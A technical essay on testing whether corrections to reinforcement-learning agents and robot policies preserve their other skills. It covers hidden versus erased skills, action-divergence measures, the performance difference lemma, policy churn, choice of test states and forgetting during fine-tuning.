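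Evaluators should also keep testing the behaviours that earlier corrections targeted. Wang and colleagues subtracted the middle drawer skill from a policy, then fine-tuned the policy on that skill and compared it with one that had never learned it. After 250 training steps, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the other policy in none. By 500 steps, both had learned the skill. The edited policy's faster learning suggests that subtraction had hidden the skill rather than erased it, although this was a single test of one skill. If a correction hides a fault in the same way, later training on something else might bring the fault back.

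A fault can also persist because an agent is still training on old data. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, a robot learned habits from several users' corrections, and one user taught it harmful ones. When training continued without that user, one of these habits levelled off at 15% of its original strength. The user's old corrections were still in the replay buffer, a store of past experience that training reuses. Deleting them reduced the habit to almost nothing. Many reinforcement learning agents use replay buffers, so a developer correcting an agent may also have to delete the stored experience that taught it the fault.

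### Why stored data missed the collapse

Running every skill is expensive. A cheaper test gives the edited policy recorded observations from demonstrations and measures how far its actions are from the recorded ones. The average error is the loss. Wang and colleagues measured it before and after the middle drawer edit:

| Skill | Loss before | Loss after | Success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the middle drawer (target) | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0% |
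| Put the bowl on the stove (control) | 0.084 | 0.140 | 100% |

The loss rose by about the same amount on both skills and was slightly higher on the control, yet the robot always failed at one and always succeeded at the other.

In another experiment, the change that raised the loss less did more harm to the robot's performance. Subtracting the middle drawer skill raised the loss by 0.09, and the robot could still put the wine bottle on the cabinet in 90% of trials. Adding the weight changes for two skills instead raised the loss by only 0.05, but success with the wine bottle fell to zero.

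The likely reason is that each stored observation comes from a successful demonstration, however wrong the policy's last action was. When the robot acts for itself, a poor grip changes what the camera sees next, which changes the next action, and the errors can grow until the arm is in a position that no demonstration covered. The loss also averages over all steps. An error of a centimetre hardly matters while the arm crosses empty space, but it can make the gripper miss the bowl. This explanation fits the results, though Wang and colleagues didn't trace individual failures to particular errors.

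Some correction methods use stored data to protect the other skills during training. For example, *VLA-Forget* (2026), a method for removing behaviour from robot policies, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta(\cdot|x),y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x))\big],$$

where D_r contains the demonstrations to preserve. The first term penalises wrong actions on those demonstrations, and the second penalises departures from the original policy θ₀, with β setting its weight. Protection of this general kind can help, but it's no substitute for running the skills. NegGrad+ also trained on demonstrations of the controls, and it still lost one of them completely.

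### A repair tested on a single task

Most corrections are meant to repair a behaviour rather than remove it. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired robot policies that had learned a bad habit from 30 flawed demonstrations mixed with 100 good ones. One robot inserted a cup correctly but tipped it over while letting go. The method finds the moment when a flawed demonstration departs from normal behaviour and trains the policy to continue from there as a good demonstration did. Every update also includes good demonstrations, and the method removes any part of the repair that directly conflicts with them.

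In simulation, the repair could use only 1% of the computation of full training. It raised average success across three tasks from 68.2% to 90.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on good demonstrations with the same budget reached 73.7%, and retraining from scratch without the flawed demonstrations reached 93.1%.

To check for damage, Zhang and colleagues ran the policies from the same starting states before and after the repair, and found that 5.0% of episodes that used to succeed now failed. On a real robot arm doing the cup task, the repair changed the policy's actions by 7.4% of their normal range around the repaired moment and by 3.1% after the robot let go of the cup. A simpler method that only pushed the policy away from the flawed actions changed them by 4.9% and 11.2%, so most of its effect fell outside the part that needed repair.

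They also measured errors on good demonstrations held out of training. The full method made smaller errors than a version trained only on the repairs. But they don't report the original policy's error, so the comparison doesn't show whether the repair made normal behaviour less accurate.

Limiting training to a small number of updates didn't prevent damage by itself. The version trained only on the repairs used the same 250 updates, but it broke 58.6% of the episodes that used to succeed, and average success fell to 39.0%. Adding the good demonstrations raised average success to 86.0%, without any of the method's other safeguards.

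These tests cover only the task each policy was repaired on, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Some of the policies started from π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, but the trials don't show whether its other abilities survived. In the platform game, the equivalent would be testing a wide-gap correction thoroughly on levels with wide gaps but never on levels with lava.

### Agents trained by reward

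The target-and-control procedure works for reward-trained agents because it requires only that testers can run the agent and score the result. Testers still need to tune on one set of starting states, test on another, and retest after every correction. Stored data can mislead for the same reason, though perhaps less badly, because an agent that learns by trial and error has practised recovering from its own mistakes. The retention percentages don't apply to these agents, since they depend on the policy, the tasks and the editing method.

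No skill-by-skill audit like the robot one seems to exist for a reward-trained agent. In the closest work, *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed habits of cooperation from teams of agents. In one task, one agent blocks a doorway and then another passes through it. The researchers compared their method, CARVE, with seven others on five benchmarks.

On three benchmarks, five of the seven rival methods removed the habit completely, but the teams' return also fell to zero. Measuring efficacy alone would have given these methods a perfect score, because a team that does nothing useful doesn't show the forbidden habit either. CARVE removed the habit on all three benchmarks and kept most of the return on two, but on the third, a cooking game, return fell from 216 to 109. The paper's headline figure, a median loss of 5.9% across the five benchmarks, does not reflect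 this drop.

Wu and colleagues also tried to bring the habits back by swapping the agents' roles and changing their starting positions. In a flocking task, the habit appeared in 16% of ordinary runs after CARVE, but in up to 29% when they swapped the roles. A target test that uses only ordinary conditions can therefore make a correction look more successful than it is.

The measure of what the team retained after CARVE is much weaker than the robot audit's. It is a single score based on total return, capped at 1. In the doorway task, return rose from 47.5 to 158.2 after CARVE, and the score was 1. A team could lose a useful skill in some situations and still score 1, as long as it gained more return elsewhere.

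The target task sometimes needs its own control. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make language-model agents forget particular sequences of actions, and reports success on the affected tasks separately from success on the others. When the forgotten sequence was the only successful one the agent had learned, success on the affected tasks fell from 100% to 92.9%.

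In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, all the training environments that the agent should remember can serve as controls. One of the paper's methods takes Q(s,a), the agent's estimate of future reward after action a in state s, and pushes it towards zero in the environment to be forgotten, while penalising changes to it elsewhere. The paper warns that the agent may still get worse in other environments, because they share features with the forgotten one and the penalty may take effect too late. It also warns against reversing the reward in the environment to be forgotten, which could disrupt behaviour everywhere.

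An agent's behaviour can change even when its estimates stay stable, so the agent still has to act in each environment. The paper measures the reward the agent collects and the number of steps it takes to reach its goal. Counting steps is useful because an agent can still reach every goal after a correction but take much longer, which a success rate wouldn't show.

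## Comparing actions state by state with comparing returns

Running every skill takes many episodes, and a lower success rate doesn't show which decision caused the failures. It takes less computation to put the original and corrected agents in the same states and record where their actions differ. This identifies individual decisions that changed, but not how much each difference reduces the return. The performance difference lemma gives the exact relation between changes in actions and changes in return.

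### Measures of how differently two agents act

An action divergence measures how differently two policies act in the same state. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of states in which the two agents prefer different actions. Total variation is the shift in probability that the locality score subtracts from 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big|.$$

KL divergence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities:

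$$\mathrm{KL}(s)=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

Suppose the agent in the platform game can only step or jump. The table shows how the three measures score three invented changes.

| State | Chance of stepping, original | Chance of stepping, corrected | Flip? | Total variation | KL |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Flat ground | 51% | 49% | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Narrow gap | 1% | 40% | No | 0.39 | 1.2 |
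| Lava edge | 0.0001% | 1% | No | 0.01 | 0.08 |

If the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, the flip on flat ground hardly matters, but at the lava edge the agent is now 10,000 times as likely to step into the lava. The flip rate does not reflect this increase. Total variation is lower at the lava edge than on flat ground, while KL is about 100 times higher. If an agent always takes its preferred action, the flip rate is the right measure, and neither the gap nor the lava edge is a problem.

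Swapping π and π′ in the KL formula would give only 0.01 at the lava edge. The swapped version mostly detects actions the corrected agent has given up, while the version above detects actions it has taken up. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetric KL, which responds to both.

Robots often choose continuous actions, such as the force at each joint. Almost any correction changes these slightly, so the flip rate would be close to 100%. Testers can instead measure the distance between the two actions, ‖a′ − a‖, after dividing each component by its usual range. KL also works for continuous actions, but it depends on how random the policies are. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, KL is Δ²/(2σ²). Doubling σ cuts KL to a quarter, even though the average actions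 are still the same distance apart. Hussing and colleagues therefore measured the distance between actions as well.

None of these measures reflects what an action leads to. For that, testers need the advantage. Let V_π(s) be the average return that the original agent collects from state s onwards, and Q_π(s,a) its average return if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The advantage of the action is

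$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s).$$

If an action in the platform game has an advantage of −0.2, taking it once lowers the original agent's chance of reaching the exit by 20 percentage points. We can get a divergence in units of return by weighting each action's advantage by the corrected agent's probability of choosing it and adding up the results.

### The performance difference lemma

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) states the lemma in the form that testers need:

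$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the change in average return. The right side is the sum of the original agent's advantages for the actions the corrected agent takes in an episode, averaged over episodes. The two sides are exactly equal, however large the correction was.

The proof is short, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives it for discounted returns. Without discounting, the advantage of an action is on average the reward it earns plus the change in V_π from one state to the next:

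$$r_t+V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t).$$

Over a whole episode, each intermediate V_π appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves the corrected agent's total reward minus V_π(s₀), the original agent's expected return from the same start. The average of this difference over starting states is J(π′) − J(π).

The original agent's choices have an average advantage of zero in every state, so a state where the agents act identically adds nothing to the sum, even if both act badly there. In the earlier example of the ledge beside the lava, the lemma assigns the whole loss to the gap. The early jump that led to the ledge has a negative advantage because the original agent would also have died there.

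Testers who have only recorded states from the original agent can use another version. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which credits the lemma to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002, writes it as

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_t\sum_s d_t^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big)\,Q_{\pi'}(s,a),$$

where d_t^π(s) is the probability that the original agent is in state s at step t. The states now come from the original agent, but the action values have to come from the corrected one. Recorded states are therefore enough only if testers also run the corrected agent onwards from them.

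### Three hundred harmless flips and one fatal flip

Suppose a level of the platform game lasts 400 steps and the original agent finishes it 98% of the time. After one correction, the agent hops instead of walking on 300 of these steps, all on flat ground. Hopping and walking are equally good there, so each flip has an advantage of zero. The flip rate is 75%, but the return doesn't change.

After a different correction, the agent acts exactly as before until it reaches a cliff edge, where it steps forward instead of jumping. The original agent had a 98% chance of finishing the level from that edge, and stepping forward reduces the chance to zero, so this one flip has an advantage of −0.98. If 1% of levels contain such an edge, average success drops by about one percentage point, while the flip rate across all levels is about 0.0025%.

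Small losses can also add up. If each of 300 flips lowered the chance of finishing by 0.1 percentage points, together they would lower it by 30 points. Whether the flip rate is high or low, there may therefore be no damage or a great deal.

To estimate an advantage, testers can restart the simulator in the relevant state, force the action and let the original agent finish the episode. They then compare the result with episodes from the same state in which the original agent chooses the first action too. A handful of runs would reveal the fatal step at the cliff. But for a flip that lowers the average return by 0.1 points, they would need about 39,000 runs of each kind even to make the standard error as small as the effect. If they suspect many tiny losses, comparing the two agents' returns directly takes much less computation.

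Many agents include a critic, a network trained to estimate Q, which could supply advantages without any extra runs. However, the critic is least reliable for actions that the original agent rarely tried, and flips often lead to those actions. Hussing and colleagues showed this problem on a toy task where actions could range from −5 to 5 but the training data covered only −3 to 0. The critic overestimated the value of actions outside that range. In one setting, the agent followed these estimates and stopped taking the actions that earned real reward. Testers can use a critic to list suspicious flips, but should confirm them by running the agent.

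### How much change is normal

A flip rate of 10% after a correction is no higher than ordinary training can produce. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DQN, an algorithm that learns Q and takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained it on Atari video games and compared the network before and after a single update on 32 stored steps of play. The preferred action changed in about 10% of the states they sampled. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

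Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this happens because many different policies earn the same return. For example, going up and then left can end in the same place as going left and then up, and moving while falling may have no effect. Fewer than half of the changes were switches between buttons that do the same thing. They also found that preferred actions changed more often where the best two actions had similar estimated values.

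They considered churn partly useful because it makes an agent try new things during training. Preventing the agent from acting on its constantly changing preferences sometimes lowered its scores. Later work found more harm. Tang and Berseth also measured churn in PPO, and in TD3 and SAC, two algorithms for continuous actions. They added a penalty for changing the network's outputs on states outside the current batch, and returns rose in most of their tests. In one test, PPO trained an enlarged network to control a simulated four-legged robot, and the penalty raised the average return from 3,014 to 4,917.

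Churn can also teach an agent to avoid places it should go. In an experiment in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent had to cross several rooms. Its value network generalised wrongly between states, and the agent learned to stay out of a room on the best route. The agent learned to go through the room when trained with a variant of PPO that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it.

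The 10% figure is therefore a reason not to panic over a high flip rate, but a correction that flips fewer actions can still be unsafe. The figure also comes from one family of algorithms on one set of games. Developers who fine-tune an agent can measure their own baseline by training copies of the original on its ordinary data for as many updates as the correction took. If the copies change as many actions as the corrected agent does, most of the flips probably come from the training process rather than from the correction's content. Those flips can still do damage, so it is important to compare returns in either case.

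Developers who retrain an agent from scratch with a changed reward also need to retrain with the old reward as a baseline, to measure how much behavior changes from retraining alone. Hussing and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks, repeating each training run ten times with different random seeds. The agents generally earned high returns, but the KL divergence between runs was very large. In one task, three agents learned visibly different running gaits, one starting with a small hop, another with a bigger hop and a third by walking. Making the agent act more randomly where its value estimates disagree cut the divergence about a hundredfold at similar returns. Without something like this, a retrained agent will differ greatly from the original even if the reward change had no effect.

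### A hotel-pricing policy that moved closer and earned less

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, give an example of a low divergence that hid a poor policy. Their policy is a table that sets a hotel's room price according to the time left, the rooms already sold and the state of the market. The table started with the same price in every state, and several automated editors then tried to make it resemble a benchmark, a fixed pricing rule. The editors could see only a report of how often the two policies chose each price in each of 12 regions of the state space, not the rule itself or the revenue.

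Each distance in the audit compares two histograms, p and q, which show how often each policy chose each price:

$$D_1(p,q)=\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 2 for histograms with no price in common. Zhu and Chang computed it in three ways:

- The pooled distance puts all of a policy's prices from all episodes into one histogram. Each policy runs on its own, so the two may face different situations.
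- The episode distance compares the two policies' histograms within each episode and averages the results, again letting each policy run on its own.
- The reference-state distance uses the states that the benchmark visited. It compares the prices that the two policies would set there, region by region, and weights each region by how often the benchmark was in it.

They tested every policy on the same 5,000 held-out episodes. Revenue is the average per available room.

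| Policy | Revenue | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Reference-state distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Edited by a language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Edited by direct conversion of the report | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Edited by tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |

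On the benchmark's own states, the policy from tree search set prices much closer to the benchmark's than the language model's policy did, with distances of 0.328 and 1.197. Yet the tree-search policy earned 98.91, less than the starting policy, while the language model's policy earned 108.47, about as much as the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the revenue gap between the language model's policy and the benchmark is −0.69 to 0.15.

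One likely reason is that a histogram doesn't record which price went with which state. Suppose the benchmark charges 100 when the hotel is half empty and 150 when it is nearly full, and an edited policy does the reverse. If both situations are equally common and fall in the same region, the distance between the histograms is zero, even though every price is wrong and the flip rate is 100%. The policy from tree search may also have led the hotel into situations that the benchmark didn't reach, which no comparison on the benchmark's states can reveal.

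The audit's measure of distance between prices doesn't explain the result. D₁ treats small and large price errors alike, so Zhu and Chang repeated the comparison with a measure that accounts for the size of the error. Tree search was still closer on the benchmark's states, at 6.04 dollars compared with 16.69 dollars.

They also ran a control in which they shuffled the report given to the language model, so that each region's errors appeared under the wrong region's name. The pooled distance was 0.294, nearly as good as with the correct report, but revenue fell to 94.30 and the episode distance rose to 0.919. The control made only 200 calls to the language model, compared with 2,500 in the main run, but this probably doesn't explain the worse results. With the correct report, revenue had already reached 105.50 after 5 restarts, half as many as the control had. The overall mix of actions can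 therefore look right even when the editor has false information about where the errors are.

The episode distance tracked revenue better among the edited policies, but the starting policy had the largest episode distance in the table and still earned more than the policy from tree search.

The audit shows that a policy can move much closer to a good reference and still perform worse, so a small divergence isn't enough to accept a correction. But the audit covers only one simulator and one benchmark policy, which may not be the best possible. It also compares histograms of actions with that benchmark's, rather than comparing actions state by state with the policy before editing. It therefore doesn't show how often a small change from the original agent hides damage.

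### Finding the decisions that matter

A correction may change thousands of actions, and testers can't examine them all. The lemma suggests where to look. How much a state contributes to the change in return, each time the corrected agent visits it, is at most

$$\mathrm{TV}(s)\times\Big(\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q_\pi(s,a)\Big).$$

The second factor is the gap between the best and worst actions, which measures how much the decision matters. The gap is close to 1 at a cliff edge and almost zero on flat ground, where even a complete change of action is harmless.

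In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) estimate how important the agent's decision is in each state, without knowledge of the agent's internals. They run many episodes in which they replace some of the agent's decisions with a default, such as repeating the last action. A state ranks high if episodes tend to succeed when the agent makes its own decision there and fail when it takes the default.

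To check the ranking, they let agents make their own decisions only in the top-ranked states. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, 31% of the states were enough to recover 90% of the original performance. The same recovery took 21% of the states in the Atari game Pong and 95% in Riverraid. In six other Atari games, the method never recovered 90%. How often the agent visits a state is a poor guide to its importance. In CartPole, the pole is usually near the centre, but the decisions matter most when it is about to fall.

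Lower-ranked states are also worth checking. Pouget and colleagues found that a good CartPole agent and a poor one agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states, and that most of the difference between them was in lower-ranked states.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, compute importance from a model of the environment. For each action, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve afterwards. A state's importance is the difference in this probability between its best and worst actions. They then check what the agent does in the most important states, restrict the model to those actions in those states, and recompute the ranking. Jumping onto the ledge beside the lava may look harmless at first, since a perfect agent could still escape. Once the model includes this agent's fatal action on the ledge,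 the decision to jump moves up the ranking.

In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, 33 of the agent's decisions were enough to classify all 196 states as safe or unsafe. Random selection required almost all of the agent's decisions. The agent, which had always started from the same place in training, was unsafe in 51 states. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible. The method requires an accurate model and an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

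The most useful list for testing a correction ranks states by importance multiplied by divergence, the two factors in the formula above. Testers can start with the states that score highest. They should include states that only the corrected agent reaches, because the result also depends on which states they examine.

### Reading divergence and return together

If divergence is low and the return hasn't changed, the correction probably did no widespread damage. It may also have had no effect, so testers should check that the original fault is gone. They should then look at every important state where the agent's action changed, because a fatal change in a rarely visited state, such as one beside lava, would barely affect the average divergence or the average return.

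Low divergence with a changed return suggests that a few decisions had large consequences. Testers can take a level where the outcome changed and find the first step at which the agents acted differently. If forcing the original action at that step restores the original outcome, they have probably found the cause. With continuous actions there may be no single cause, because tiny differences can build up over many steps. The divergence may also be low only because it was measured on states the original agent visited, while the corrected agent visits different ones.

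When divergence is high but the return is the same, the agent may have switched between equally good actions, as the hopping agent did, or gains in one place may be offsetting losses in another. To check for such losses, testers should break the return down by behaviour and look for flips with large negative advantages. Even if they find none, the change may matter to people who work with the agent. Zhu and Chang note that a hotel's operators may want a policy to stay predictable, whatever it earns. If so, testers should count predictability among the things to preserve.

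High divergence with a changed return means the correction altered much of what the agent does. If the return fell, developers can compare the result with ordinary training or a random edit of the same size, then try a smaller or narrower correction. If the return rose, they still need to run the same controls.

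## Choosing the states and episodes to test on

A locality score depends on both the correction and the evaluation distribution, which is the set of states or episodes on which testers compare the original and corrected agents, and the weight they give to each. The same correction can look almost harmless on one distribution and fairly damaging on another.

### One correction, three scores

Suppose an environment has 100 states, each agent always takes the same action in a given state, and a correction changes the action in 10 of them. If D(s) is the weight on state s, locality is the total weight on the states where the agents still agree:

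$$\text{Locality}_D=\sum_s D(s)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\pi'(s)=\pi(s)\big].$$

| Evaluation distribution | Weight on the 10 changed states | Locality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original agent's visits | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Corrected agent's visits | 8% | 92% |
| Every state equally | 10% | 90% |

All three scores are correct, so a report that gives only one of them should say which distribution it used.

The two agents act identically outside the changed states, so they must reach those states in the same share of episodes. The corrected agent visits them 16 times as often because, once there, it stays longer or keeps coming back. In episodes of 200 steps, the original agent spends an average of one step there and the corrected agent spends 16, perhaps pacing back and forth on a ledge that the original agent just crosses.

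The success rate can change by no more than the share of episodes in which the original agent enters a changed state. For example, if the agent makes 20 visits to changed states over 20 episodes, any outcome could change if there is one visit per episode, but at most 5% can change if all the visits fall in a single episode. This limit holds only if the two agents behave identically in all other states, which is rarely true after a change to a network's weights.

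### States from the agents' own runs

States visited by the original agent are the easiest to use. Developers often have recordings of them already, and reusing these for every correction makes the scores comparable. Tests on these states show whether the correction preserved ordinary behaviour, but they miss hazards that the original agent rarely met and any new states that the corrected agent reaches.

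The states the corrected agent visits include those new places. They are also the states the performance difference lemma uses when it is written with the original agent's advantages. But testers have to collect them again after each correction, so different corrections are tested on different states. These states also leave out any that the corrected agent no longer reaches. If it now dies at the first gap, the recordings contain nothing from later in the level, and testers won't notice a broken skill there. It is therefore worth scoring both sets of states and reporting the scores separately.

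Logs from deployment show which situations occur in real use and how often, including some that nobody thought to simulate. But they can't show what would have happened after a different action unless testers can rebuild the situation in a simulator. They also come from the original agent, and contain few hazards unless they are very large. Collecting them can be expensive where failures are rare, as *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) points out for self-driving cars.

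Training records are a poor substitute for any of these. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, train a programming agent by reinforcement learning and retire tasks that it always solves, because these no longer teach it anything. The training reward then covers only the remaining tasks, so it can't show that the agent can no longer solve a retired one. Developers who train this way need to include the retired tasks in their tests.

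### Grids of starting states and lists of hazards

Testers can place an agent directly in a state instead of waiting for it to get there. In the platform game, they might choose ten gap widths, ten approach speeds and ten distances from the edge, then run both agents from all 1,000 combinations. This tests rare situations as thoroughly as common ones and can expose failures that runs from the usual start would miss.

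*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyses such a case in theory, for models that reason through a problem in steps. If a model rarely reaches some group of intermediate states during training, it may never learn to continue from them. Its success rate from the usual start can still be high because few attempts reach those states, but attempts that start in them fail.

A grid grows quickly as variables are added. With ten values each, six variables instead of three would require a million starting states. Even then, a narrow range of dangerous states can lie between two grid points. Some combinations of values may also be impossible in a real episode, so failures there don't matter. But testers shouldn't discard a state just because the original agent never reached it, since the corrected agent might.

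Experts can list hazards, such as lava at the end of a downhill run. This focuses testing where a failure would be serious, but it takes the experts' time and misses anything they didn't think of. An automatic alternative is to use the agent's own value estimates. Du and Driggs-Campbell call a state critical by this standard if the best action's estimated value is far above the average across actions, and they explain why these estimates are a poor measure of danger.

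For example, a car might be following another at a safe distance with cars on both sides. Changing lanes or accelerating would cause a crash, so the state counts as critical even though the car is in no danger. Just before an unavoidable crash, all actions have similar values, so the state doesn't count as critical.

Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label dangerous states and trained a classifier on the labels. They used the classifier to guide an automated search for crashes by a simulated highway driving agent. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of unsafe steps in the crashes, as judged by a set of formal driving rules, was 32%, compared with 21% when the search was guided by the distance to the car ahead. Using the agent's value estimates gave only a slight increase over the distance-based search. This is limited evidence from one simulator, and the study aimed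 to find failures rather than compare two agents.

Testers who start from an expert's list of hazards should begin each episode early enough that the agent can still avoid the hazard, because a changed action can't do much damage once a crash is unavoidable.

### States where competing behaviours come apart

Averages can also hide an effect because in most states the agent has no real choice between the behaviours in question. The agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* is a simulated mouse that was rewarded for finding cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner of the maze, so seeking the cheese and heading for the corner led to much the same actions. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

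The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The path to the cheese and the path to the corner often start out together and then split. The researchers call the square where this happens the decision square, because the agent's move there shows which way it is heading. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no such square and the maze can't be used to tell the two goals apart. From 10,000 random mazes, the researchers kept 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the area where it was placed during training. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

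They then found 11 channels (groups of activations) in the network that seemed to track the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should barely change the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The table shows how much it changed.

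| Measurement | Same cheese position | Different or random position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most likely action changed at the decision square (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| Average shift in action probabilities over all free squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |

At decision squares, moving the cheese made a change of action 3.6 times as common. Averaged over all squares, the effect was only 1.4 times as large. The two rows use different measures and different mazes, so dilution may not explain the whole gap, but it can easily produce one. In a maze with 300 free squares, completely reversing the agent's choice at the decision square adds only a third of a percentage point to the average. The researchers warn that their average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at pivotal squares.

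They also tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. They computed the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted this difference while the agent ran. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese. In some mazes, the steered agent behaved just like the unsteered agent with the cheese removed, but in a few it did not. This comparison is a good test for side effects because removing the cheese shows how an agent that ignored it would behave, and any departure from that behaviour is outside the intended scope.

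Once testers have a rule for finding decision squares, a program can apply it to thousands of mazes with little computation. The difficulty is knowing which behaviours compete. In the platform game, good test states would be edges where jumping early and jumping late lead to different outcomes, including lava pools that only a late jump clears. Testing decision squares also reveals little about behaviour in the rest of the maze, since an agent could make the right choice at the fork and then get stuck in a corridor.

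### Skills that disappear where the agent stops going

Fine-tuning makes the choice of states especially important, because it can destroy a skill in places that the agent isn't visiting. Wołczyk and colleagues show how with a task small enough to work through by hand. An agent has to walk right along a line to fetch an apple and then walk left to bring it home. It observes the number −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of stepping right is

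$$\pi(\text{right}\,|\,o)=\sigma(wo+b),$$

where o is the observation, w and b are the agent's only two parameters, and σ turns any number into a probability.

The agent has already learned the return trip, so it knows to step left when it observes c. Fine-tuning starts at home, and until the agent reaches the apple it learns only from the way out. Suppose an update makes stepping right more likely there. Working out the gradients shows that for every unit by which wo + b rises on the way out, it rises on the way back by

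$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

None of the change carries over if c is 1, but about 98% does if c is 0.1, so learning to walk out makes the agent forget how to walk home. In the experiments, forgetting was indeed worse for small c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent was less likely to reach the return trip early in training and relearn it.

The main experiments, published in 2024, used much harder environments. In the dungeon game NetHack, the researchers started with a network trained to imitate a strong hand-written bot, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning. The network rarely got past the first level, so early fine-tuning covered little beyond it. Two of the versions they compared also penalised departures from the old policy, one on the states the agent was currently visiting and the other on stored states from the bot's games.

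| Agent | Average NetHack score |
|---|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty on stored states | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty on currently visited states | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent worse than one trained from scratch. The average score revealed this damage, but not which skills the agent had lost. To find out, the researchers let the bot play until it reached a particular level, then saved the game. They made 200 saves for each of two levels and measured how many points each agent added when it played from them.

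One of these levels contains Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The agent lost this skill under plain fine-tuning. The penalty on currently visited states also did poorly at preserving it, because at first the agent never reached the puzzle. The penalty on stored states kept training the agent on it. Ordinary games would have been almost useless for this comparison, since average progress on Sokoban over 1,000 complete games per run was 0.04 with the penalty on visited states and zero with the penalty on stored states.

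The same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a series of rooms. The agent had learned to play from Room 7 onwards and was then fine-tuned from the first room. In tests that started the agent in Room 7, its success rate dropped long before it could reach that room by itself. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the room, but never returned to its original level. With a penalty on stored states, the rate stayed close to that level.

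The simulated robot arm from the same study provides the best evidence that unvisited states caused the forgetting. The arm didn't forget the jobs it already knew when they came first in the sequence instead of last, which let it practise them from the start. In the original order, success on one of these jobs had fallen to zero after 100,000 training steps, even though the network still gave high probability to many of the correct actions. Comparing actions on a few states from that job could therefore have missed the collapse.

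These networks all had fewer than a billion parameters, and later work on larger models is more reassuring in some respects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of correct output. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between it and the original model, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and attributed this mainly to training on the model's own current outputs.

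This is consistent with the NetHack result, because an agent can forget less than it would under supervised training and still lose skills it has stopped practising. The 2025 experiments used language models, and *RL's Razor* also used robot models. A language model gets its next question whether or not it answered the last one correctly, whereas a game agent that fails on the first level never reaches the second. A low KL divergence on the new task is encouraging, but testers still need to start the agent from later levels.

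Language models trained by reinforcement learning can forget individual problems even without this obstacle. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found that a reasoning model was getting roughly 190 problems wrong out of the about 500 it had solved at some point during training. A method that reviewed old problems reduced this to 155. Some of these losses may be noise, since a model that solves a problem half the time will often appear to have lost it. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) finds a similar, persistent gap between past and current success in agents that use software tools. It counts tasks that at least k earlier saved versions of the agent solved. Setting k above 1 excludes tasks that only one version solved, perhaps by luck.

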